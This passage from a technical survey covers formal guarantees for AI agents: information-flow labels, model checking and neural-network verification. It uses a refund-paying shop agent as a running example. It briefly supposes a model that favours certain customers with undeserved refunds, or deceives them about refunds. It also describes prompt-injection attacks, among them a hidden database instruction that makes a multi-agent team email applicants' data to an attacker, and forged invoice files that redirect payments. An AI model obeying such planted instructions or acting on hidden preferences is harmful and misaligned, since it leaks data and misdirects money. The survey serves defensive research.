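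Two choices made the test easier than a real deployment. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field untrusted only if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but a shop can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Their policies also did not check tool arguments, so R3 would need stricter policies.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in 2026 with GPT-5.2 and found that task completion depended heavily on whether the policies were on. They compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda. Randori practises its plan in a simulated world first, because error messages from real tools would otherwise make each new attempt untrusted. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tests another design that fixes the plan in advance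 and checks the labels of arguments.

| System and test | Tasks completed, policies off | Tasks completed, policies on | Successful attacks, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, four settings, GPT-4o | 50–65% | 41–59% | 0 |
| CaMeL, banking, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 38% | 0 in 231 completed runs |
| Randori, banking, GPT-5.2 | Policies always on | 75% | 2 in 432 runs |
| SPA, AgentDojo | 53% | 29% | 0 |

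The banking test has only 16 tasks, so the margins of error are wide, at about 19 percentage points either way for Randori and 27 for CaMeL with policies. The attack figures are also limited evidence about labels, because only 47 of the 144 combinations of task and attack test them. Garby and colleagues found that in the other 97, the attack needs a step that would never appear in the plan, so fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to defeat it.

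A programming language's type system can serve a similar purpose. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write its actions in Scala. Secret data comes in a wrapper, and the compiler rejects any code that would pass the contents to a function with side effects, such as sending a message. Garby and colleagues report that their system, Tacit, resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

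### Several agents and long memories

A guarantee that holds for each agent may not hold for a team of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent treated the summary as untrusted but pasted it into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

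The remedy was to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with separate channels. The agents had no policies on data, so the tests measured only whether an attacker could change the plan.

Memory can cause the same problem over time. In Girrens and Wang's example, on Monday an agent saves an invoice that contains an attacker's bank account, and on Tuesday the user asks it to "pay the invoice we discussed yesterday". SPA stores the label with the invoice, so the account number is still untrusted on Tuesday.

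### Labels that spread

A label marking data as untrusted or secret spreads to everything computed from that data, and nothing removes it automatically. After enough steps, an agent may have almost no trusted or public data left to work with, a problem called label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in teams of agents, without a language model. In the simulation, an agent that touched secret data kept the secret label permanently. The researchers measured the effect as the share of tool calls that introduced secret data or were made by an agent with that label.

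With five agents and four sensitive calls out of twenty, routing messages through a central coordinator raised this share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Labels spread less when the work was divided among more agents, but the number of links to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. Labels still spread even with ideal links, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to remove them.

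On realistic tasks, SPA's task completion fell from 53% to 29%, mainly because many plans passed untrusted tool results to actions that required trusted ones. A policy that enforces R3 would reduce task completion for the same reason at any shop whose customers give their account numbers by email.

### Exceptions that people approve

The simplest way to recover the lost tasks is to ask a person whenever a policy would block a call, but this leads to approval fatigue. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of permission requests from its coding agent and pay less attention as requests accumulate.

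Labels can reduce the number of approval requests, since the agent has to ask only about actions that its policies can't show to be safe. Flowsh uses labels this way for agents that type commands into a computer. Like Tether, it holds back a command's file changes until it has checked them. It also stores labels with the files, so the labels carry over to later sessions. Compared with a permissive sandbox that asked about every action it couldn't guarantee was safe, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed office task and 22.5 times fewer per completed command-line task. Its task completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower.

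A person can also approve the data instead of each action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email listing ten tasks. If the user endorses the email, relabelling it as trusted, the agent can do all ten without asking again. The paper's agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer human decisions than earlier designs. But a user who endorses an email approves everything in it, including any instructions they didn't notice.

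### Instructions found in documents

Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to pay a bill. Costa and colleagues found that FIDES failed many of these tasks because its policies, as intended, blocked the agent from making a payment once it had read the file.

Randori can complete such tasks because its planning model can endorse a file before anyone has read it. When Garby and colleagues removed this ability, task completion with the model Qwen3.7-plus fell from 75% to 62.5%. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited this ability. The user told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request. The same kind of attack succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation, and CaMeL's developers consider it outside the threats CaMeL addresses.

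A label records only that the instruction came from a file, so it is the same for a genuine invoice and a forged one. A shop that pays suppliers could avoid the problem by registering their accounts in advance and taking only the invoice number from the document, but it would then have to register each new supplier by hand.

### Bad choices made from trusted data

Labels don't prevent mistakes the model makes without an attacker's involvement. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent saw the trusted amounts and dates, decided a large payment looked suspicious, and changed the password without reading the untrusted descriptions. It completed the task and broke no policy, but the policy checks would also have allowed the change if its guess had been wrong.

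The refund agent could likewise confuse two customers called Anna Berg. Both account numbers are in the company's records and trusted, so R3 permits a payment to either. A model that had learnt to favour certain customers could also pay them undeserved refunds without using any untrusted text. Girrens and Wang explicitly exclude such alignment failures from what SPA defends against. Noninterference would still hold in both cases, because no email would have changed which account the agent paid.

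## Model checking the agent's workflow and its error rates

A policy gate and data labels restrict individual tool calls. Other faults come from the order of events, such as when two payments overlap or two agents wait for each other forever. Model checking explores every state a system can reach, so it can find these faults before the shop deploys its agent. If the model includes probabilities, model checking can also calculate how often the agent will fail.

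### The workflow as a state machine

Many scaffolds already prescribe an order of steps. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes an agent for engineering simulations whose scaffold is a finite state machine, meaning a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. To carry out one step of a plan, the agent starts in GENERATION, where the language model writes the modelling operations, and then moves to VERIFICATION. If the check fails, the agent goes to REFINEMENT and then back to VERIFICATION. It can also wait in ASK_HUMAN until an engineer replies.

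Five states might be enough to model a single refund: reading the email, looking up the order, waiting for approval, paying, and closed. Logicians write such a model as a Kripke structure K = (S, S₀, R, L), where S is the set of states, S₀ is the set of possible starting states, R is the set of permitted steps between states, and L gives the facts true in each state, such as "a manager has approved this refund".

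The language model is far too large to include in this structure, so engineers replace it with a free choice. Wherever the scaffold would call the model, the checker tries every output the scaffold would accept. The model can write an unlimited number of texts, but after an email the scaffold might accept only three requests (look up the order, ask the customer a question, close the case) and reject everything else. If no sequence of choices leads to a violation, the result holds for any language model, including one that follows a thief's instructions.

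The drawback is false alarms. The checker may report a path on which the model asks a customer the same question 50 times, which a real model would almost never do. The shop then has to decide whether to change the scaffold or accept the possibility.

*Agentproof* (2026) presents a tool that extracts the graph of steps from agents built with four major frameworks. It checks the graph for structural faults, such as dead ends and exits the agent can never reach, and prints a path that shows each one. Of the 18 workflows tested, 5 had structural faults, and 10 failed a policy that requires a human approval step. The checks took less than a second even on graphs with 5,000 nodes. But checking only the order of steps can miss errors in the data. A refund workflow would pass if every path to payment went through an approval, even if the manager approved 200 and the agent then paid 1,800.

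### "Always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators for time. Two of them, which AgentLTL also uses, are enough for most of the shop's rules: G means "always" and F means "eventually". For a single refund, R1 (no payment above 1,000 without a recorded approval) becomes

G(large payment → approved)

and R4 (the shop eventually pays every approved refund) becomes

G(approved → F paid)

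Here "large payment" is true in any state where the agent is paying more than 1,000, and "approved" is true once the records contain an approval for the same amount and account.

The checker refutes R1 by finding a path to a state with a large payment and no approval. Refuting R4 requires a run that never ends, so the checker looks for a path to an approved refund followed by a loop in which nobody pays. Free choice makes such loops easy to find, because the model can look up the same order repeatedly. MarkovSim's workflow has a similar loop between VERIFICATION and REFINEMENT. Unless something limits the number of refinements, a checker will report that a step might never finish.

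One remedy is to assume that the model will eventually choose to pay. The proof then goes through, but it relies on an assumption about the model that nobody has proved. A safer remedy is to change the scaffold so that it passes the case to a person after five attempts. If nothing else can stall, the shop can then prove

G(approved → F(paid ∨ passed to a person))

whatever the model does. The proof doesn't show that the person will pay.

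### Two payments at the same moment

Suppose the shop has already paid out 9,000 today when it approves two refunds of 800, and its software handles them at the same time. For each refund, the software first checks that today's total plus the new payment is at most 10,000. It then pays and adds the amount to the total. A model checker tries every order of these steps and finds this one:

| Step | Event | Paid so far today |
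|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check refund A: 9,000 + 800 = 9,800, so allow it | 9,000 |
| 2 | Check refund B: 9,000 + 800 = 9,800, so allow it | 9,000 |
| 3 | Pay refund A | 9,800 |
| 4 | Pay refund B | 10,600 |

Each check was correct when the software made it, but the shop has now broken R2, its daily limit of 10,000. The four steps can happen in six orders, four of which break the limit. In the remaining two, the software finishes one refund before it checks the other, which it then correctly refuses.

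A tester could run this software thousands of times without seeing the fault, because it occurs only when the second check falls in the brief gap between the first check and the first payment. The checker finds it regardless of timing. The shop's records could also hide the fault. If the software saves the total it calculated during the check, it writes 9,800 twice, so the records show 9,800 although the bank has paid out 10,600.

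The fix is to combine the check with the addition, so that the software reserves the 800 in one indivisible step before it pays. A second run of the checker would confirm that the software now refuses one of the two refunds in every possible order. Because the language model does not cause this fault, even a model that never made a mistake could trigger it on a busy day.

### State explosion

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of refunds. If each refund can be in any of five states, two refunds have 25 combinations and ten have about 9.8 million. A checker that examines a million combinations a second would take about ten seconds for ten refunds, three years for twenty, and 30 million years for thirty. Adding a running total in whole units from 0 to 10,000 multiplies the count by 10,001. If the state also included 100 words of the email, drawn from a vocabulary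 of 50,000, the count would have more than 470 digits.

Engineers keep the model small by leaving out whatever the rule doesn't depend on. To find the simultaneous-payment fault, the checker needs only two refunds and a total in steps of 100, without any email text. But finding no fault with two refunds doesn't prove that thirty are safe. For that, the shop needs a general argument, such as the proof by induction for its gate.

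Bounded model checking avoids listing the states. It asks a solver whether any path of k steps breaks the rule:

Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (the path breaks the rule)

If 9,000 has already been paid at the start, the solver finds no violation of R2 for k = 3 but finds the fault at k = 4. A clean result for one run length therefore gives no assurance about longer runs, which is a serious limit for agents that work for days.

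### Thirty properties for teams of agents

A team of agents can get the order of steps wrong in more ways than a single agent can. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) models a host agent that splits a user's request into sub-tasks and hands these to other agents and tools. A second model tracks each sub-task across eleven possible states, from CREATED to an end state such as COMPLETED, including retries and fallbacks. The paper lists 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the sub-task life cycle.

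Their formulas combine G and F with A, "on every possible path", or E, "on at least one path". The first property is

AG(request → AF response)

which means that every request eventually gets a response. Another property lets the host start a sub-task only after all the sub-tasks it depends on have finished. The framework is meant to expose faults such as circular delegation, in which agent A hands a task to agent B and B hands it straight back. It also targets privilege escalation, in which an agent without access to a payment tool persuades another agent to use it.

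The list has gaps that matter for refunds. One property requires the host to start every sub-task before it replies to the user, but not to wait for the sub-tasks to finish. So the host could tell a customer that her money was on its way before the bank had accepted the payment. The properties also make ERROR and CANCELED permanent, but not COMPLETED, so software that reopened a completed refund and paid it again could satisfy all 14 properties.

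One property's formula also doesn't match its English version, which requires that it is "always possible" to reach a state where the host replies. The formula, EF response, requires only that this is possible at the start. The correct translation is AG EF response.

Some of the properties are really assumptions about other systems. Two of them require every external call to get a response eventually, but the host can't force another agent to answer. The rule that the host uses only validated agents and tools relies on a validation module that Allegrini and colleagues assume works correctly. They haven't checked the properties against any real agent's code, and they leave automatically extracting models from code to future work. For now, the list is most useful as a starting point for developers writing their own specifications.

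### Translating plans into logic

If an agent writes its plan in English, the plan must be translated before a model checker can process it. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, a J.P. Morgan study, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used language models for this translation. The language model turns each fact into a true-or-false variable and each action into a step with conditions and effects, and adds a counter that keeps the actions in order. It writes the plan's purpose as F(goal), and NuSMV, a standard model checker, then checks whether the plan reaches the goal.

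Ramani and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on a simplified version of PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems. They also asked the same models to judge the plans directly, without any formal check:

| Language model and method | No usable result | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, translation and model checking | 34.61% | 52.06% |
| GPT-5, translation and model checking | 6.87% | 95.89% |
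| GPT-4o, direct judgement | 0% | 80.37% |
| GPT-5, direct judgement | 0% | 99.59% |

Direct judgement was more accurate for both models, and for GPT-5 it took about a third of the time. If the unusable results count as failures, GPT-5's accuracy with model checking falls to about 89%. Most of its errors were rejections of valid plans. It rejected about 7% of the valid plans it could translate, while only about one in 180 of the plans it accepted was invalid.

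The formal method produces a model, a formula and, after a failure, a path showing what went wrong, all of which a person can inspect. But the proof applies only to the translated model, which may not match the agent's plan. Ramani and colleagues found several cases in which GPT-5's model passed the check without fully capturing the original plan. Their accuracy figures don't measure this problem, because a faulty translation can still produce the right verdict. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark that examined translations directly and found that only 24.8% to 34.2% of those into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models probably translate better, but someone still has to compare each translation with the plan.

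### Probabilities instead of free choice

Free choice does not distinguish a mistake the model makes once in a million runs from one it makes every day. A shop that can accept some failures may prefer to know their probability. The standard tool for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and a table Tr(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state, not on how the system got there.

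A typical requirement is

P≤p [F bad]

which means that the chance of ever reaching a bad state is at most p. To check it, the model checker calculates x(s), the highest chance of reaching a bad state from state s. This is 1 if s is bad and 0 if no bad state is reachable from s. Otherwise

x(s) = maxₐ Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′ and the maximum over all actions a.

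Suppose the refund agent looks up a customer's account. In 89% of attempts it finds the right account, in 1% it finds the wrong one and pays it, and in 10% the lookup times out and the agent tries again. If x is the probability that the agent eventually pays the wrong account, then x = 0.01 + 0.10x, so x is about 0.011, or 1.1%. The agent meets a 2% limit but exceeds a 1% limit, because each timeout gives it another chance to find the wrong account.

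Because the formula takes a maximum, some choices can be left without probabilities. The shop can leave all of the language model's decisions open and assign probabilities only to events that no email can influence, such as a power failure at the bank. The bound then holds for any language model. Assigning probabilities to the model's decisions usually gives a lower, more useful bound, but that bound holds only while the model's behavior matches those probabilities.

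### Five language models in three games

Gross and colleagues, whose frozen-lake proof covered sixteen squares, applied this kind of probabilistic check to five small open models in three simple games. In the taxi game, the player has to reach a petrol station before the fuel runs out. In the stock market game, it must not go bankrupt. For comparison, they checked a policy for each game that they had trained by trial and error. The results are the exact chances of failure:

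| Player | Taxi runs out of fuel | Falls into the lake | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0% | 98% | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 97% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained policy | 0% | 18% | 0% |

These models are tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of what a modern agent could do. The method is more interesting because it gives exact figures without looking inside the language model. The model's size is therefore almost irrelevant to whether a check is feasible, which depends on the number of states and the time the model takes to answer in each one. The largest completed check covered 691 states. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake.

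Mistral's perfect score on the lake is no better than that of a gate that refuses every call. Mistral never fell in the water, but it could reach only four squares and the goal is at least six moves from the start, so it had no chance of winning.

Gross and colleagues fixed the randomness, so each result applies to only one combination of model, random seed and prompt wording. Changing a sentence in the prompt could change every figure in the table. The method also needs a player without memory, but the refund agent bases its decisions on a long record of emails and tool results, so almost every situation it encounters is a new state.

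### Probabilities learned from the agent's own runs

The rules of a game specify the chance of slipping on the ice, but a shop has to estimate its probabilities from experience. Koohestani's AgentGuard makes these estimates while the agent works. It records each step, updates a Markov decision process with the observed frequencies, and regularly reruns Storm, the model checker that Gross and colleagues also used. If a result crosses a threshold, AgentGuard can alert a person or trigger an automatic response.

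Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which uses 14 tools to fix software bugs. In the illustration, after forming a hypothesis about a bug, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. AgentGuard uses such figures to calculate the chance of a successful repair and the expected number of rounds. A very high expected number of rounds suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, so the operator can stop it before it wastes more money.

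This is useful for controlling costs, but it isn't a safety guarantee. Koohestani asks for the maximum chance of success and the minimum number of rounds, which assume that the agent always makes the best available choice. A guarantee would need the minimum chance of success and the maximum number of rounds. The learned model can also miss rare events. If the refund agent has never paid a wrong account in 200 refunds, Storm will calculate that the chance of a wrong payment is zero, unless the software corrects for the small sample. That is correct for the learned model but may not be for the agent. Developers also have to define the states by hand, and any difference they overlook is averaged out. If new customers' refunds go wrong ten times as often as old customers' but both share a state, the figure will be wrong for both groups.

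The states can also come from data. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a method that extracts compact state machines from records of agent runs and uses them to predict failures and stop runs early. These machines summarise what agents have done, while the free-choice model of a scaffold covers everything the software lets an agent do, including steps no agent has taken yet.

### Contracts between components

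A long workflow is easier to analyse in parts. Under an assume-guarantee contract, a component must produce a given result whenever certain conditions hold. In the probabilistic version, it does so with probability p. The shop might have one contract for finding the right account (99.9%) and another for paying that account exactly once (99.99%). At least 99.89% of refunds then go through correctly, even if the two failures never coincide.

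Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that a safe agent needs three such contracts because the relevant facts become available at three different times. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit three rooms and check that the residents are drinking enough. One layer checks the plan against the request and the home's rules before the robot moves. A second layer checks conditions on site and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A third controls the robot's movements and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption.

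In an illustrative example, the three layers have success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. Their failure rates add up to 23%, so the whole system is safe at least 77% of the time, however the failures overlap. The general lower bound is p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2. If we also know each layer's success rate given that the earlier layers succeeded, we can multiply these conditional rates. The illustrative values give 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86%. A weak layer is hard to make up for. If the second layer's success rate drops from 90% to 75%, the lower bound falls from 77% to 62%, and raising the other two layers to 99% raises it only to 73%.

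One of the paper's other formulas is wrong. It adds the chances that two layers fail together to the lower bound, but leaves out runs in which all three fail. In the paper's example, this supposed lower bound is 83.0%, above the exact value of 82.6%. The multiplication is also exact in principle, but it gives 85.7% for the same robot because the invented inputs are inconsistent with each other. A company that measured its rates in separate experiments could easily have the same problem, and each calculation would look sound by itself.

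Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to estimate these rates for agents, because an agent's steps depend on one another and layers that share a language model can fail together.

They also argue that a language model's randomness makes a yes-or-no guarantee for the whole system ill-defined. This goes too far, because the proof about the shop's gate holds for every possible output. Probabilities are needed for properties that depend on the model choosing well, such as paying the right one of two customers with the same name.

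### How error rates add up and change

Small error rates add up over a long run. If an agent makes a mistake in 0.1% of its actions and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 actions is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To bring this below 1%, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 100,000. The result also depends heavily on the estimated error rate. If the true rate is 0.05%, the chance is 39%, and if it is 0.2%, the chance is 86%. If mistakes are not independent, an average rate of 0.1% is compatible with almost any chance of at least one mistake. That chance could be as low as 0.1% if all the mistakes happen in the same few runs, but a bad run would then contain hundreds of them.

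An attacker can greatly raise the error rate. Bensalem and colleagues cite tests in which leading language models failed to recognise 12% of requests that fell outside their assigned job, and 71% when the testers disguised the requests. If a thief finds an email that fools the refund agent half the time, sending it once is as risky as about 700 ordinary actions with an error rate of 0.1% each. Rules that protect against theft therefore need a proof that holds whatever the model chooses.

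Changing the model can have a similar effect without any attacker. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) reports an experiment with three cooperating agents from a Google tutorial, one each for answering weather questions, greeting the user and saying goodbye. Their workflow has five states, and one rule requires the greeting agent to greet the user and then immediately hand the conversation back. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, all ten runs followed the rules, although ten runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 25%. With a small Llama 3.2 model in two of the agents, three of ten runs broke the rules. In one of those three, the greeting agent tried to hand the conversation to itself.

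Both tests used the same workflow and rules, so a free-choice proof about that workflow would have held for both models, but an error rate measured with Claude would not have applied to Llama.

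## Proving properties of the language model itself

The proofs about the gate and the workflow hold whatever text the language model writes. They can't show that the refund agent will pay the right one of two customers called Anna Berg, because that depends on how the model processes an email. Proving that would require analysing the model's neural network, which has billions of learned numbers, or parameters.

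### Checking a whole range of inputs at once

Verifying a neural network f means choosing a set X of inputs and a condition C on the outputs, and then proving

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies C

or finding an input that breaks the condition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a standard example called ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network reads five numbers about the situation. One property requires that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never reports that the way is clear.

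A verifier doesn't run the network on one input at a time. It sends a whole range of values through the network and works out which outputs are possible. Many networks are built from units that compute ReLU(x), which equals x if x is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a network with two such units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

The largest value of f(x) is 1, because f(x) is the distance from x to zero. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, bounds each unit separately. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2 for the sum. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that f(x) ≤ 1, because the method doesn't account for how the units are related: they can't both be large for the same x.

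Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs zero and the sum is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs zero and the sum is again at most 1. But if k units need such a split, there can be 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a billion for k = 30.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splits. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. These two lines sum to 1, so f(x) ≤ 1 follows without a split. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, propagates linear bounds like these through the network on a graphics processor and makes splits where the bounds are too loose to decide whether the property holds.

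### How hard the problem is in theory

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. One of the competition's benchmarks shows why this is hard by turning 3-SAT formulas into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on three variables each, and solving it means choosing true or false for each variable so that all the conditions hold. A formula with v variables and c conditions becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden units, which can produce a certain output only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT formula, which no known method is.

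In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger claim that 3-SAT needs exponential time. The NP-completeness result still stands because it never depended on the hypothesis, but one can no longer use the hypothesis to argue that verifiers must take exponential time in the worst case. This makes little difference in practice. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/log n) steps would be enough to refute the hypothesis, but for a formula with a billion variables, the exponent would still be about 33 million.

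Worst-case results also poorly predict which networks are hard to verify. In the competition, four tools solved all 100 of the 3-SAT instances, which had up to 100 variables. The winner solved only 38 of 60 questions about image classifiers, and many of those questions were chosen because they were difficult.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams took part in the 2026 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which had 24 benchmarks in its main track. The year before, there were 8 teams and 16 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a tool its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

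These are some of the winner's results:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct advice over ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around some paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
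| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to the image | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one pixel value and all 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Verification of small networks has improved. The first attempts at the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a time limit of about two minutes per question.

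VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but the number of parameters is only part of the difficulty. Another benchmark has networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only five of their inputs can vary, so the set of inputs is much easier to divide up.

Current language models are transformers, so the competition's transformer benchmark matters most here. Its networks have two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties in this benchmark, 77 more than the winner. That may be a real advance, but the benchmark is a poor test of it because its designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples. A tool that wrongly answered "proved" would therefore rarely be caught. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

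Other tools made mistakes too, including NeuralSAT, which came fourth and had 94 such answers. Most verifiers don't yet produce a proof that a small independent program could check, the way Lean's kernel checks proofs, and the organisers hope to require one eventually. Many also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the network runs with rounded numbers, so a result very close to the limit can depend on which computer runs it.

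### From image classifiers to language models

Kimi K2, an open language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the competition's vision transformers.

Memory is one obstacle because, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, standard verifiers must fit the network's parameters and the coefficients of all the bounding lines on a single processor. They adapt methods from the training of large models to spread this data over several processors. This doesn't tighten the bounds, which are loose for transformers because each layer multiplies numbers computed from one part of the text by numbers computed from another, and straight lines fit such products badly.

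Text also poses a problem that images don't, because a word can't be changed by 1%. A language model first turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and verifiers usually let these numbers vary within a small range. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its method keeps the products exact instead of replacing them with lines. The paper's ranges of 0.001 to 0.002 reach only 3–7% of the way to the nearest other token, so they contain no sentence except the original.

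For results about the whole network, Zhang and colleagues also replace a proven error bound with an estimate from samples, doubled as a safety margin. On a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, their method certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks failed on 90.9%. Each case took about 45 minutes.

A larger model appears in *BlockCert* (2025), which compares TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, to a copy rebuilt from simpler descriptions of its blocks. If the copy of block i is off by at most εᵢ, and each later block j stretches a difference by a factor of at most Lⱼ, the final error is at most the sum over all blocks of

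εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · Lₙ

The theorem has a proof in Lean. However, the values of εᵢ come from a sample of prompts, and the paper claims no guarantee for all inputs. The formula also shows how errors can grow with depth. TinyLlama has 22 blocks, so if each one could double a difference, an error in the first block could become about two million times larger by the end.

Sometimes the property to be proved is false, and even a perfect verifier would only report the failures. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's predicted next token in 21% of cases.

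The competition's closest benchmark to language tests two sentence filters. One detects questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other detects medical questions. A separate language model, which the proof doesn't cover, turns each sentence into an embedding of 30 numbers. The verified network, which has 128 hidden units, then classifies the embedding. For each sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and drew the smallest box containing all of their embeddings. The winner found counterexamples for 61% of the boxes, but a counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any real sentence.

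All of these text results apply only to inputs close to a given sentence. The shop needs a result that covers every email, including those unlike any it has received. The competition also includes properties that must hold for all permitted inputs, such as safety checks for simple control systems, but the networks involved have only two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters.

### Neural agents with a memory

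*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies small agents against rules in temporal logic. The agents use recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers from each step to the next as memory.

They give an example that shows how quickly simple bounds can fail. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, lie between 0 and 1 at every step, and the network updates its memory z, which starts at zero, as follows:

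z_new = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z_old)

The second inner term is always at least as large as the first, so z stays at zero. Interval arithmetic misses this because it bounds the two terms separately. It allows z to rise by 1 at each step, so its bound on z is 3 after three steps and would be 1,000 after a thousand. Hosseini and colleagues therefore use interval bounds where they are good enough and a slower, exact solver where they are not.

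In one test, an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Hosseini and colleagues proved that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole within the required angle forever, in a version of the physics made of straight-line pieces. The proof took 5 to 12 seconds, depending on the angle. Like the proof of the shop's daily limit, it relies on an invariant, here a set of positions and memories that the system can never leave.

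Their largest network has two layers of 32 units and lands a simulated spacecraft. Checking its tilt after one step took at most a tenth of a second, but checking after ten steps took 6 to 10 minutes. In a test with several agents, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. A language model takes one step for every token it writes, so even a short reply to a customer can take a hundred steps.

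### Properties without a formula

A faster computer would not help prove a property that nobody can state precisely. Even rules about outputs must be stated carefully. Suppose the shop wants to prove that the model never writes pay(900, 5512) after reading a thief's email. A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, apart from the effects of rounding. If the scaffold draws at random from all of these tokens, there is always some chance of that output, so the claim is false for every language model, however well trained. The shop could instead prove that the probability is below some limit, or have the scaffold always choose the most likely token.

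"The model does not deceive" is much harder to state formally. If the refund agent writes "we sent your refund yesterday" and the shop didn't send it, the sentence might be a lie or an honest mistake, depending on what the model had represented as true and why it wrote the sentence, neither of which appears in the text. A formula about inputs and outputs could usefully forbid false statements about refunds, but it would also treat honest mistakes as violations and miss true statements chosen to mislead the customer.

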